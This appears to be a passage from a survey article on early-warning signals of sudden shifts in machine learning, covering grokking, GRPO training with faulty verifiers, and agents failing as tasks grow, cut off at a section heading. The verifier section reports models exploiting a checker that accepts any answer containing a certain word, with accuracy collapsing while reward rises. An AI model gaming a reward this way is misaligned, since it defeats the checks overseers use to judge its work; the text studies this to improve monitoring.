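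*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) found critical slowing down in a language model's output. The study varied the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks its next word. At intermediate temperatures, the text took longer to settle into a steady mix of word types. This slowing emerged at about the same stage of training as the transition itself, and the study did not test it as a warning of grokking.

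#### Disturbing a network in training

Lin and Wang ran the most extensive perturbation experiment. At hundreds of points along the plateau, they copied a network's complete training state, raised or lowered the copy's weight decay for 500 epochs, and then returned the weight decay to its original value. They recorded how much earlier or later each copy generalized than the original. The experiment covered 70 runs and 239,260 copies.

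Early in the plateau, the size of the change in weight decay had no consistent effect on when the model generalized. Later, larger increases reliably made it generalize sooner, and larger decreases delayed it. In the main example, this pattern emerged around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 95%.

The researchers also compared the solutions that the copies and the original reached by measuring the test error along a straight line between their weights. After early disturbances, the error often rose along the line, so the copy had reached a separate solution. After late disturbances, it hardly rose, although the shift in timing remained.

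The network behaves more like a ball rolling slowly along a valley than a marble at rest in a bowl. The ball returns to the valley floor after a sideways push but stays ahead after a forward one. This result fits Kim's steady drift better than it fits an old state losing stability. Lin and Wang did not measure how quickly the sideways deviations fade, so they did not test for critical slowing down.

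The ordered responses cannot serve as a live warning either, because each one is known only after the copy has generalized. The false-alarm rate is unknown because every run analyzed grokked. For one task, the researchers trained 1,000 networks, found a clear enough transition in 105, and analyzed 30 of those.

#### An alarm tested on networks that never grok

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, proposed using slow oscillations in the first few epochs to predict whether a network will grok. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tested a different signal more directly for false alarms. They recorded the probabilities that a network gave to the correct answers for 100 training examples and fitted a simple linear model to how these probabilities changed over a short window.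 Their method raised an alarm when the error of this fit rose far above its usual level for that run.

They tested it on 17 new runs, of which 5 grokked and 12 did not.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs with advance warning | Other runs with an alarm | Share of these alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 times the usual error | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 31% |
| More than 10 times, in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 40% |
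| More than 20 times the usual error | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 40% |

Since 29% of the runs grokked, the most sensitive rule was hardly better than assuming that every network would grok. The middle rule gave a median lead of 1,068 steps, with an uncertainty range from 142 to 2,426. Wang and colleagues also ranked whole runs by the same signal, which separated those that grokked from those that didn't well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but raising an alarm during training requires choosing a threshold.

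They also added equal amounts of noise to networks at different times. Over the next few steps, the networks deviated about three times as far when the signal was high as when it was low. This result comes closest to linking a warning signal to weakening stability before grokking, although a larger deviation could come from a stronger initial response as well as from slower recovery. The alarm threshold did not carry over well to another set of seeds, where the middle rule raised no false alarms but missed every network that grokked.

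## Noisy rewards and collapse in reinforcement learning of language models

Language models learn mathematics and programming partly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, and the checker gives a reward of 1 to each answer it marks right and 0 to each it marks wrong. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely. But checkers make mistakes. Unit tests miss bugs, and a program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculate how unreliable a checker can be before training makes the model worse.

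Their calculation concerns group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. For each problem, it samples a group of answers and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If the checker accepts two answers out of eight, those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If it gives all eight the same mark, the model learns nothing from that problem.

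### An equation for the share of wrong answers

Let p be the probability that the model's answer to a problem is wrong. The checker accepts right answers at the true-positive rate, TPR, and wrong answers at the false-positive rate, FPR. The difference between them is

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect checker has J = 1. A checker with J = 0 accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and one with a negative J accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

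The checker accepts a share q of all answers, where

q = TPR·(1 − p) + FPR·p = TPR − J·p

The standard deviation of the rewards is s = √(q(1 − q)). The average advantage is therefore (TPR − q)/s = J·p/s for a right answer and (FPR − q)/s = −J(1 − p)/s for a wrong one.

Now suppose that the model controls p through a single number z, with p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A small increase in z raises the logarithm of the probability of a wrong answer at the rate 1 − p, and changes that of a right answer at the rate −p. GRPO weights these effects by the advantages. Averaging over right and wrong answers, with η as the learning rate, gives

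dz/dt = η·[p(1 − p)·(−J(1 − p)/s) − (1 − p)p·(J·p/s)] = −η(J/s)·p(1 − p)

Since dp/dz is also p(1 − p), the share of wrong answers follows

dp/dt = −η(J/s)·p²(1 − p)²

Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side, so wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. At J = 0, every value of p is a resting state, and only the randomness of sampling moves the model. The states p = 0 and p = 1 exist on both sides of this threshold but exchange stability there. The equation has no hysteresis, because the direction of change depends only on the current sign of J.

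### Slower learning near the threshold

The table shows how long the share of wrong answers takes to fall from 50% to lower levels, in units of 1/η. The checker with J = 0.20 accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The checker with J = 0.05 accepts 52.5% of right answers and 47.5% of wrong ones.

| J | Time to 10% wrong | Time to 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 33 | 266 |
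| 0.05 | 133 | 1,081 |

Learning takes four times as long at J = 0.05 as at J = 0.20, because s is close to 1/2 in both cases, which makes the speed proportional to J. Rad and colleagues say that noise changes the "rate" of learning but not its "fate". With a fixed training budget, this distinction may not matter much, since a model that would need ten times as many steps looks like one that cannot learn.

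A collapse can also be slow to undo. If a model's accuracy has fallen to 0.16%, almost 99% of groups of eight answers contain no right answer to reinforce. According to the equation, even with a perfect checker, reaching 50% accuracy from there would take about 11 times as long as from 12.8%, roughly the starting accuracy in Rad and colleagues' experiments.

### Experiments with a deliberately faulty checker

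Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion weights, to write Python programs. They flipped an accurate checker's verdicts at random with set probabilities. Each condition had five runs of 1,410 training steps. The table shows the change in accuracy on 594 held-out problems, in percentage points. The last column is the equation's prediction if every problem is equally hard and η is chosen to match the result with the perfect checker.

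| J | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Measured change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | +5.8 | +3.7 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | +3.2 | +3.6 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | +1.8 | +1.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | +0.6 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | −12.6 | −0.4 |

For J of zero or more, the equation matches the results fairly well. It also explains why the two checkers with J = 0.3 gave different results. The stricter one gave fewer rewards, so the rewards had a smaller spread, and dividing by that spread made the advantages larger. Rad and colleagues instead explain the difference with their formulas for the end of training, but in those formulas the more lenient checker does better.

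When J is below zero, the equation correctly predicts that accuracy falls, but the drop, to 0.16%, was about thirty times as large as predicted. Rad and colleagues suggest that answers may have become too long as the model got worse. The training software cut off overlong answers and gave them no reward, which would have lowered J further. The model also uses the same weights for every problem, so it may have learned to answer badly in general, an effect the equation leaves out because it covers one problem at a time. The reported results include no values of J between −0.1 and 0 or between 0 and 0.3, so they do not locate the threshold precisely.

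Other experiments gave broadly consistent results. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of checker errors. In one study, researchers reversed the marks on a share of the training questions, so that J was 0.2 with 40% reversed and 0 with 50% reversed. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics test with 40% reversed, compared with 76% without errors, but learned nothing with 50% reversed. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, where J is 0.4 and the equation predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

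The type of error matters too. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), average accuracy was 48.4% with a clean checker, 47.8% when the checker rejected 10% of right answers, and 46.8% when it accepted 10% of wrong ones, although J was 0.9 in both noisy cases. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines ordinary test suites that let some faulty programs through but still have a J well above zero. As predicted, training did not increase the share of faulty programs that passed, but in two of three model families this share stayed flat instead of shrinking.

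### Errors that a model can exploit

The equation assumes that a checker's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. Suppose instead that the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of ordinary wrong ones, but always accepts an answer containing a certain word. If 1% of wrong answers contain the word, J is 0.84, which looks safe. But training favors the word from the start, because a wrong answer containing it always earns a reward, while a right answer earns one only 90% of the time.

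J depends on which wrong answers the model gives, so it falls as the word spreads. It becomes negative only once about 89% of wrong answers contain the word. Anyone who monitored only J would not see it approach the threshold until the exploit had become common.

In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in a clean run. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. They conclude that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

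A checker can also become less accurate as the model changes. One run, like Ding's study, rewarded answers that matched the model's own majority answer. Within 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48%, while the average reward kept rising.

### Why the standard indicators fail here

Near p = 0, the equation is approximately

dp/dt = −η(J/s₀)·p²

where s₀ is the spread of rewards at p = 0. The recovery rate is the slope of the right-hand side at the resting state, with the sign reversed. The slope of p² is zero at p = 0, so the recovery rate is zero for every positive J. (If the checker never rejects a right answer, p^(3/2) replaces p², and the slope is still zero.) The usual formula then gives a lag-1 autocorrelation of 1 whether J is 0.05 or 0.95, so there is no healthy baseline from which it could rise.

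The variance formula does not apply either, because it assumes noise of constant strength. Here, the noise comes from sampling a limited number of answers and shrinks as p approaches zero.

Disturbances still fade, but in proportion to 1/t instead of exponentially. If something raises p from 0 to 2%, p takes about 120 time units to halve at J = 0.20 and about 500 at J = 0.05. The overall speed of recovery or learning therefore still depends on J. Inferring changes in J from this speed requires comparing disturbances of the same size, since smaller ones take longer to halve, and keeping the learning rate and problem difficulty the same.

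The average training reward can be misleading because it rises on both sides of the threshold. It equals TPR − J·p, and p falls when J is positive and grows when J is negative. In the condition with J = −0.1, the reward rises from 58.7% to 60% according to the formula, while accuracy collapses.

A more direct approach is to have a trusted checker re-mark a sample of the model's answers and estimate J from the results. Getting an estimate two standard errors above zero takes about 50 right and 50 wrong answers if the true J is 0.20, and about 800 of each if it is 0.05. The check can be done before training and repeated during it. If J falls gradually, repeated checks can show that it is nearing the threshold, but an average J can hide an exploit, as the example with the special word shows.

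### A penalty that can restore the classic warning

Many training runs add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back toward a reference model, usually the one it started from. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, this adds a term to dp/dt:

−β·p(1 − p)·[ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))]

where β is the strength of the penalty and p₀ is the reference model's share of wrong answers. At J = 0, the only resting state is p₀, and the recovery rate there is β. The usual indicators then have a baseline, but recovery does not slow to zero at J = 0.

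Rad and colleagues' equation can have two stable states if the reference model is wrong less than about 4.5% of the time, although they conclude that there is always a single stable state, which moves smoothly as J changes. For example, with p₀ = 0.5%, β = 0.002η and s = 1/2, the share of wrong answers in the low-error state rises from 0.5% to 1.4% as J falls from zero to about −0.075. The low-error state then meets an unstable state and disappears, and the share of wrong answers climbs to about 89%. The model does not return to the low-error state until J rises above about −0.02.

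This is a saddle-node bifurcation with hysteresis. The recovery rate falls from β to zero as the system approaches the bifurcation, so critical slowing down could give a warning. The experiments in the table above do not test this, because Rad and colleagues trained without a KL penalty.

### Turns per episode

Most reports of warning signs in language-model training come from runs where nobody knows the threshold. These reports need to distinguish a warning, which comes while the old behavior is still stable, from early detection of a collapse that has already begun. If J is fixed and negative, for example, wrong answers start to spread at the first training step, so only early detection is possible.

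Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a warning sign in the training of a search agent, a language model that answers questions by searching for documents and reading them over several turns. In four training runs, about fifteen steps before the reward fell, the number of turns per episode became erratic and rose. When the number of turns exceeds 1.5 times the baseline, Verma recommends saving a copy of the model immediately, then lowering the learning rate or controlling the entropy (a measure of randomness) of its output.

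Verma calls the 1.5 a rule of thumb calibrated on these runs, not a universal threshold. The evidence is also limited because all four runs used variants of the same unsuccessful method, which normalized each part of the reward separately. One run ran out of memory around step 213 without learning anything, and another had learned nothing by about step 250, so it is unclear how far their rewards could have fallen. Verma doesn't report a separate lead time for each run or a false-alarm rate from healthy runs, where an agent might also take more turns as it learns to search more thoroughly.

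Verma's explanation is that the agent's strategy has already broken down when the number of turns rises, and the reward reflects this later. If so, the rise in turns detects the breakdown early. The fifteen-step lead may still be enough to save a usable copy, but it does not show that the earlier strategy was losing stability before it broke down.

### Entropy and the spread of rewards

The signal researchers watch most often is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next words. Low entropy means the model nearly always writes the same thing. In one of Verma's runs, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The answers within each group became so similar that they earned the same reward, and learning stalled. But in other runs, low entropy accompanied useful improvement.

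Entropy can also miss a failure. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe agents whose reasoning remains varied but stops depending on the problem. To detect this, they calculate how likely the model is to produce a given piece of reasoning for each problem in a batch, then check whether the actual problem scores highest. With 64 problems, guessing would succeed 1.6% of the time. A related measure of this dependence correlated at 0.39 with final performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy measures. These correlations support using it to measure current quality, but they do not show how early it would warn of a failure. Gupta and Joshi recommend against relying on entropy as a sign of health.

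The spread of rewards among attempts at the same task sometimes falls before the average reward does. In *RAGEN* (2025), the spread fell sharply at training step 40 for an agent crossing a slippery frozen lake, and its average reward collapsed at step 90. In a box-pushing task, both fell at around step 10. Critical slowing down would make fluctuations grow, but the spread shrank in both tasks. A falling spread is also ambiguous, because rewards become just as similar when an agent almost always succeeds. On the frozen lake, performance was near its best when the spread fell.

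*RAGEN* also reports sudden jumps in the size of the gradient, at step 90 in the frozen lake task and step 110 in the box task. Training was unlikely to recover after these jumps, so they mark a collapse already under way.

### A warning rule tested on new runs

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested a warning rule on runs not used to set the rule's thresholds. The agents carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. They earned a reward for completing a task and a small bonus when their predictions of what they would observe next became more accurate.

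The bonus was harmful because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of attempts. When every attempt in a group fails, small differences in the bonus can determine the advantages. Bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as bonuses of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would. Shrinking the bonus therefore does not help. The agents learned to repeat actions with predictable results until they predicted perfectly and completed no tasks. When Wang removed the division by the standard deviation, success reached 52%, about the same as without the bonus.

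The rule raises an alarm once entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and episodes have reached 95% of their maximum length. Wang set these thresholds using four collapsed runs and then tested the rule on fourteen others. It raised an alarm in all three runs that collapsed, 73, 53 and 13 steps before success settled near zero, and in one of the eleven that did not. With so few runs, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 40%. Wang did not apply the rule to five collapsed runs that finished later.

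Entropy alone would have raised more false alarms. In one healthy run, it fell to 0.04 just before success jumped from 28% to 59%. The combined rule can also miss collapses, because some larger models collapsed under a different training method without their episodes becoming long.

High prediction accuracy and very long episodes are features of the collapsed state, so this rule also mainly detects collapse early. Its value depends on whether the alarm comes while the agent can still recover. When Wang phased out the bonus early in training, the agent avoided collapse and reached 40% success. In another run, Wang removed the division by the standard deviation 70 steps after success first reached zero, and the agent completed no tasks in the next 50 steps. In the main run with a model of the same size, performance began to decline about 40 steps before success reached zero. An alarm only 13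 steps before the collapse would probably have come after that decline began.

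## Language-model agents that fail suddenly as tasks grow

A language-model agent can reliably succeed at a task but fail almost every time when the task gets somewhat larger. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so the control parameter is the task. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai argue that such agents abruptly lose track of their surroundings once there is too much to follow. They call this world-model collapse, where a world model is the agent's picture of the situation it acts in.

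### A grid of tasks in three simulators

Song and Cai built three simulators that track the true state of the world at every step. In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms, containers and slots in a required order. In GraphNav, it looks for a target room while keeping track of keys, switches and doors. In ToolDAG, it calls software tools, some of which need the results of earlier calls.

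The difficulty of a task depends on two numbers. The state size is how many things the agent has to track, such as the rooms, containers and items in the puzzle. The state dependency is how many conditions an action depends on. For example, a door may open only with the right key and switch. The main grid had 16 cells, combining state sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 with state dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, made 100 runs in each cell, each on a newly generated task with a limit of 40 steps.

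At every step the agent calls the language model three times. The first call reads a written record of the world and picks an action. The second updates the record with what the agent then observes. The third checks the action for mistakes but cannot block it. The record has a fixed structure, so Song and Cai could compare it directly with the true state.

They counted a drop in success between neighboring cells as a cliff only if a statistical test, at the 1% level, showed that it exceeded 30 percentage points. With 100 runs per cell, passing this test requires a measured drop of roughly 41 to 46 points.

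### Where success drops

In the puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in every run at size 5 and in none at sizes 20 and 40. At size 10, its success fell as dependency rose. The boundaries between success and failure had different shapes in the other simulators. In GraphNav, size and dependency both affected success, and in ToolDAG, dependency already reduced success at size 5.

A finer scan of the puzzle, with the dependency held at 1, placed the threshold for Claude Haiku 4.5 near 14. The same procedure gave these values for four models:

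| Model | Threshold size |
|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9 |

Song and Cai write that stronger models reach the threshold later, but GPT-4o-mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, has the latest threshold of the four models. The threshold may depend as much on how well a model keeps a record in the required format as on its general ability.

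The puzzle became the main environment partly because success in it dropped steeply. In a pilot, Song and Cai raised the dependency in each candidate environment, with two models and 10 runs per level. Only the puzzle met their criteria. Success had to change in one direction, both models had to show the same trend, and each model's success rate had to drop by at least 20 percentage points, or two runs, between neighboring levels.

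This procedure favors environments where performance drops suddenly. The bias is probably limited, though, because the pilot varied the dependency, while the puzzle's steepest drop came as its size increased, and performance in both rejected environments also collapsed on the full grid.

### The record fails before the actions

For failed runs near the threshold, Song and Cai checked whether the record failed before the agent took its first invalid action. They counted the record as failed once its agreement with the true state, averaged over recent steps, fell below half. Across the three simulators and two models, the record failed first in 71% to 78% of the runs and at the same step in 22% to 26%. The invalid action came first in at most 3%. The record's failure led by a median of two steps.

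Average agreement fell from 79–88% three steps before the invalid action to 37–46% at that action. Many individual runs must have followed a less steady course than this average. Two steps before the invalid action, the average was still 63–73%, even though the record had already failed in at least half of the runs. Either the remaining runs had much better records at that point, or some failed records had partly recovered.

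The agent's design also partly explains why the record goes wrong before an action fails. The agent chooses actions by reading the record, but many wrong entries don't affect the next action, so the record can be badly wrong before an action fails. And the comparison covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often the record's accuracy drops below half in runs that succeed.

Two steps of warning could be enough for an automatic monitor to stop the agent, but outside a simulator the monitor would have to observe the world again to check the record. The warning also applies only within a single run. Predicting whether a larger puzzle would cross the threshold would require knowing whether the record gets less accurate at sizes where the agent still succeeds.

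### How small errors make a cliff

Song and Cai reason that if errors simply accumulated, success would decline gradually as tasks got harder. The arithmetic does not support this. If an agent must get every step right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, a run of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. Over 40 steps, a per-step reliability of 99% gives 67% success, 95% gives 13%, and 90% gives only 1.5%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length at which success falls to one half:

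t = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

This is 69 steps at a reliability of 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%.

To see whether the same mechanism could produce the cliff in the puzzle, suppose that every run takes 40 steps and that the error rate per step grows smoothly with puzzle size. An error rate of 1.7% at size 14 gives a 50% success rate at that size. The table shows the success rates if the error rate grows in proportion to the size, its cube or its fifth power.

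| Size | Proportional | Cube | Fifth power | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 61% | 78% | 88% | falls with dependency |
| 20 | 37% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| 40 | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the agent were equally likely to lose track of each item at each step, the error per step would be roughly proportional to the size, and success would decline far too slowly to match the measurements. An error proportional to the cube of the size would already produce a drop large enough to pass the 30-point test, because the size doubles from one cell to the next. An error proportional to the fifth power matches the measurements well. It gives an error per step of 0.3% at size 10, 1.7% at size 14 and 10% at size 20, which is a steep rise without a jump.

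The results therefore rule out the most gradual kind of error accumulation, but errors could still accumulate smoothly. Longer solutions could also explain part of the steepness. If larger puzzles need more moves, the agent has more chances to go wrong, and the 40-step limit could by itself cause a sudden drop in success.

### Are the jumps made by the score?

The same arithmetic underlies an older dispute about language models that seem to gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer consists of five tokens (words or pieces of words) and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the probability of getting each token right rises from 50% to 90%, accuracy rises from 3% to 59%, while the average number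 of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the error rate, from 2.5 to 0.5.

They tested the idea on arithmetic with models of the GPT-3 family. The jumps disappeared when they measured how far each answer was from the correct one instead of counting correct answers. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under one of two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives partial credit.

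Later work found jumps that remain when performance is scored differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice tests began to improve only once the training error fell below a certain level, even when performance was measured by the probability the model gave to the correct choice. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. The clusters that Zhao and colleagues found across random seeds are another example.

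The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also objects to the criterion Schaeffer and colleagues used for a jump. Their index divides the total change in performance by the typical change from one model to the next. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, most people would call the last step a jump, but the index is only 8.5, and the survey puts the cutoff at 100.

An all-or-nothing score can thus create a jump, but some jumps have another cause. Either way, the drop in success is real for someone who needs a whole task done. The choice of score matters for explaining the drop and for whether a more gradual decline could have warned of it.

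### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Partial credit is the easiest to add. Suppose an agent earns credit for each step it completes before its first error in a 40-step task. With per-step reliabilities of 99%, 95% and 90%, it completes on average 82%, 41% and 22% of the steps. Partial credit therefore declines much more gradually than the rate of complete success, which falls from 67% to 1.5%. If agents lost track of everything at a certain task size, partial credit would also drop sharply between neighboring sizes.

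A finer grid helps too. If agents attempt every size between 10 and 20, a true jump should stay within a single step.

The most direct evidence would be the error rate per step, measured while the record is still correct. If that rate rises smoothly through size 14, compounding is enough to explain the sudden failure. The error rate after a mistake is also worth measuring, because the simple formula assumes that a mistake does not change it.

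Sinha and colleagues measured this in a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. On every turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the runs went on.

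To find out why, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Larger models stayed more accurate over a long, error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not lose accuracy this way, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

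Errors that lead to more errors are a form of positive feedback, and strong enough feedback could make reliable behavior unstable. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) attributes failure on long tasks less to how often an agent makes errors than to a first error that the agent does not notice.

### Stronger models and realistic tasks

Other puzzle studies found similar drops. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of partial failures between stable success and collapse, in which models state the rules correctly and then break them. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reasoning models wrote longer reasoning as puzzles got harder, then shorter reasoning as they neared collapse. This shortening might serve as a warning, but it began very close to the collapse.

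In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As they added subtasks, success dropped sharply in all four areas, earliest on websites and later in operating systems and databases. They treat the breaking point as a region, not a single value.

The longer website and robot tasks were made by joining separate ones. An agent that completes each of three tasks 60% of the time completes all three only 22% of the time, even if the tasks do not interfere with one another. If reliability per subtask stays constant as subtasks are added, success falls fastest at first. So where success stayed fairly stable and then dropped, reliability per subtask had probably declined as the subtasks accumulated.

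On realistic work, scores that give partial credit decline less sharply. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks, in 23,392 runs. In software engineering, average partial credit fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks that take two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The number of steps an agent needs can explain part of this difference, since some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes require only four to eight tool calls.

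Some models declined steeply. Mistral Nemo's success rate fell from 54% on short tasks to 12% on medium ones, and its partial credit fell from 0.57 to 0.21, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the drop. Khanal and colleagues say the drop is steeper than independent errors would produce, because those would give a success rate of about 29% (0.535²) on medium tasks. This calculation assumes that medium tasks are twice as long as short ones, but short tasks take up to 5 minutes and medium ones take 5 to 30. If medium tasks were five times as long, the predicted success rate would be 4%, and the actual decline would be gentler than predicted.

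The best-known data on task length come from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks agents can complete by how long those tasks take humans. Ord (2025) showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fits these data well. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the chance of failure per minute falls as a task proceeds.

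Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates at different task lengths cannot show whether an agent's chance of failure changes during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent solves half of the one-hour tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. If the chance of failure per minute is constant within each kind of task, the success rates at two hours are 81% and 1%. Their average is 41%, higher than the 25% given by squaring 50%, so failure seems to become less likely over time even though the chance per minute stays constant for each kind of task.

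Repeating the same tasks can help show whether success rates differ between them. If every one-hour task had a 50% success rate, two attempts at the same task would both succeed 25% of the time, compared with 41% in the mixed example. When Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence that the risk of failure falls during a task. For the five strongest models in one release of the data, the results pointed to a rising risk.

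This conclusion depends on several assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, and the result for a second release depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The difficulty for the agent could also grow faster than the time humans need. Zhao therefore recommends testing the same task at several lengths and inserting errors along the way.

Realistic failures may leave more time for a warning than the two steps in the simulators. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the failure, but no agent acted on the contradiction in 88% of those runs. A monitor that compares an agent's beliefs with its observations might catch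 such errors early, although its false-alarm rate is unknown.

### Finding a threshold with fewer runs

Song and Cai say they used simulators instead of realistic tasks because searching for thresholds is costly. Much of that cost is avoidable. In 12 of the 16 puzzle cells, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded or always failed, so 1,200 of the 1,600 runs gave little information about where the threshold lies.

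The information from one run is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of success at that size. A run where P is 50% is therefore worth about 25 runs where it is 99%. An efficient search concentrates its runs where outcomes are mixed:

1. Find a small size at which the agent nearly always succeeds and a large one at which it nearly always fails.
2. Test the size halfway between them, and keep the half in which success changes. Starting from 5 and 40, five rounds narrow the range to about one unit.
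3. Spend the remaining runs on new tasks at sizes where success is around 20% and 80%.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve, which gives both the threshold and its steepness.

Suppose success falls from 88% to 12% over four units of size. With 20 runs at each size in the first two steps and 100 runs in the third, the search uses 240 runs and locates the threshold with a standard error of about 0.25. One row of the original grid uses 400 runs and shows only which two sizes the threshold lies between. In the second step, the search is likely to move in the wrong direction only near the threshold, where the mistake has little effect. The method assumes that success falls steadily with size, so a few runs at other sizes are a sensible check.

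Sinha and colleagues used such a halving search to find how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could do 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet could do 432. Because thresholds can differ this much between models released within months of each other, a search that takes little compute and can be repeated for every new model is more useful than one detailed map.

### Raising and lowering the task size in one session

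Each run in the grid started afresh, so the results cannot reveal hysteresis. To test for it, an experimenter could give one agent a series of puzzles in a single session, keeping its transcript throughout, and raise the size from 5 to 20 before lowering it again. If the agent started to fail at size 14 on the way up but did not succeed again until size 9 on the way down, its performance would depend on its history as well as on puzzle size.

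This gap alone would not prove that the agent has two stable states. On the way down, the transcript is longer and contains more mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues found that each of these can reduce accuracy. To help separate these two effects, one control session could have the same length but contain only small puzzles, and another could repeat the full sweep with the agent's earlier mistakes replaced by correct answers.

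A further test would hold the size at 12 and start some sessions with a correct history and others with a history full of errors. If the two groups still performed differently when the sessions reached their maximum length, both reliable and unreliable behavior would probably be stable at that size. If they converged, a recovery rate could be calculated from the time they took. Repeating the test at sizes 10, 11 and 13 would show whether critical slowing down occurs near the threshold.

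## Forecasting a shift within a single conversation

A language model computes each word from the text so far, including the words it has already written, so an answer can change course without any outside event. The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo have derived a formula for when this happens, first published in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). It gives the number of desirable outputs a model produces before it switches to undesirable ones, such as false or dangerous statements. It follows the text as it grows, whereas the exact methods for recurrent networks search for resting states. All the formula's inputs are available before the answer begins.

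### Attention and the context vector

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that you can picture as an arrow. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results, so (1, 2)·(3, 4) = 3 + 8 = 11. The dot product is large when the arrows are long and point in similar directions.

Attention is the operation that combines information from different tokens. Johnson and Huo start from its smallest unit, a single attention head, in a simplified form:

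1. Take the dot product of the last token with every token in the text, including itself.
2. Raise e to the power of each result and divide by the sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.
3. Average the vectors of all the tokens with these weights. The average is the context vector, c.
4. Choose as the next token the candidate whose dot product with c is largest.

A trained head also multiplies the vectors by learned matrices, which the simplified version leaves out. Greedy decoding, which always chooses the top candidate, removes all randomness from the output.

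### Immediate, delayed or absent

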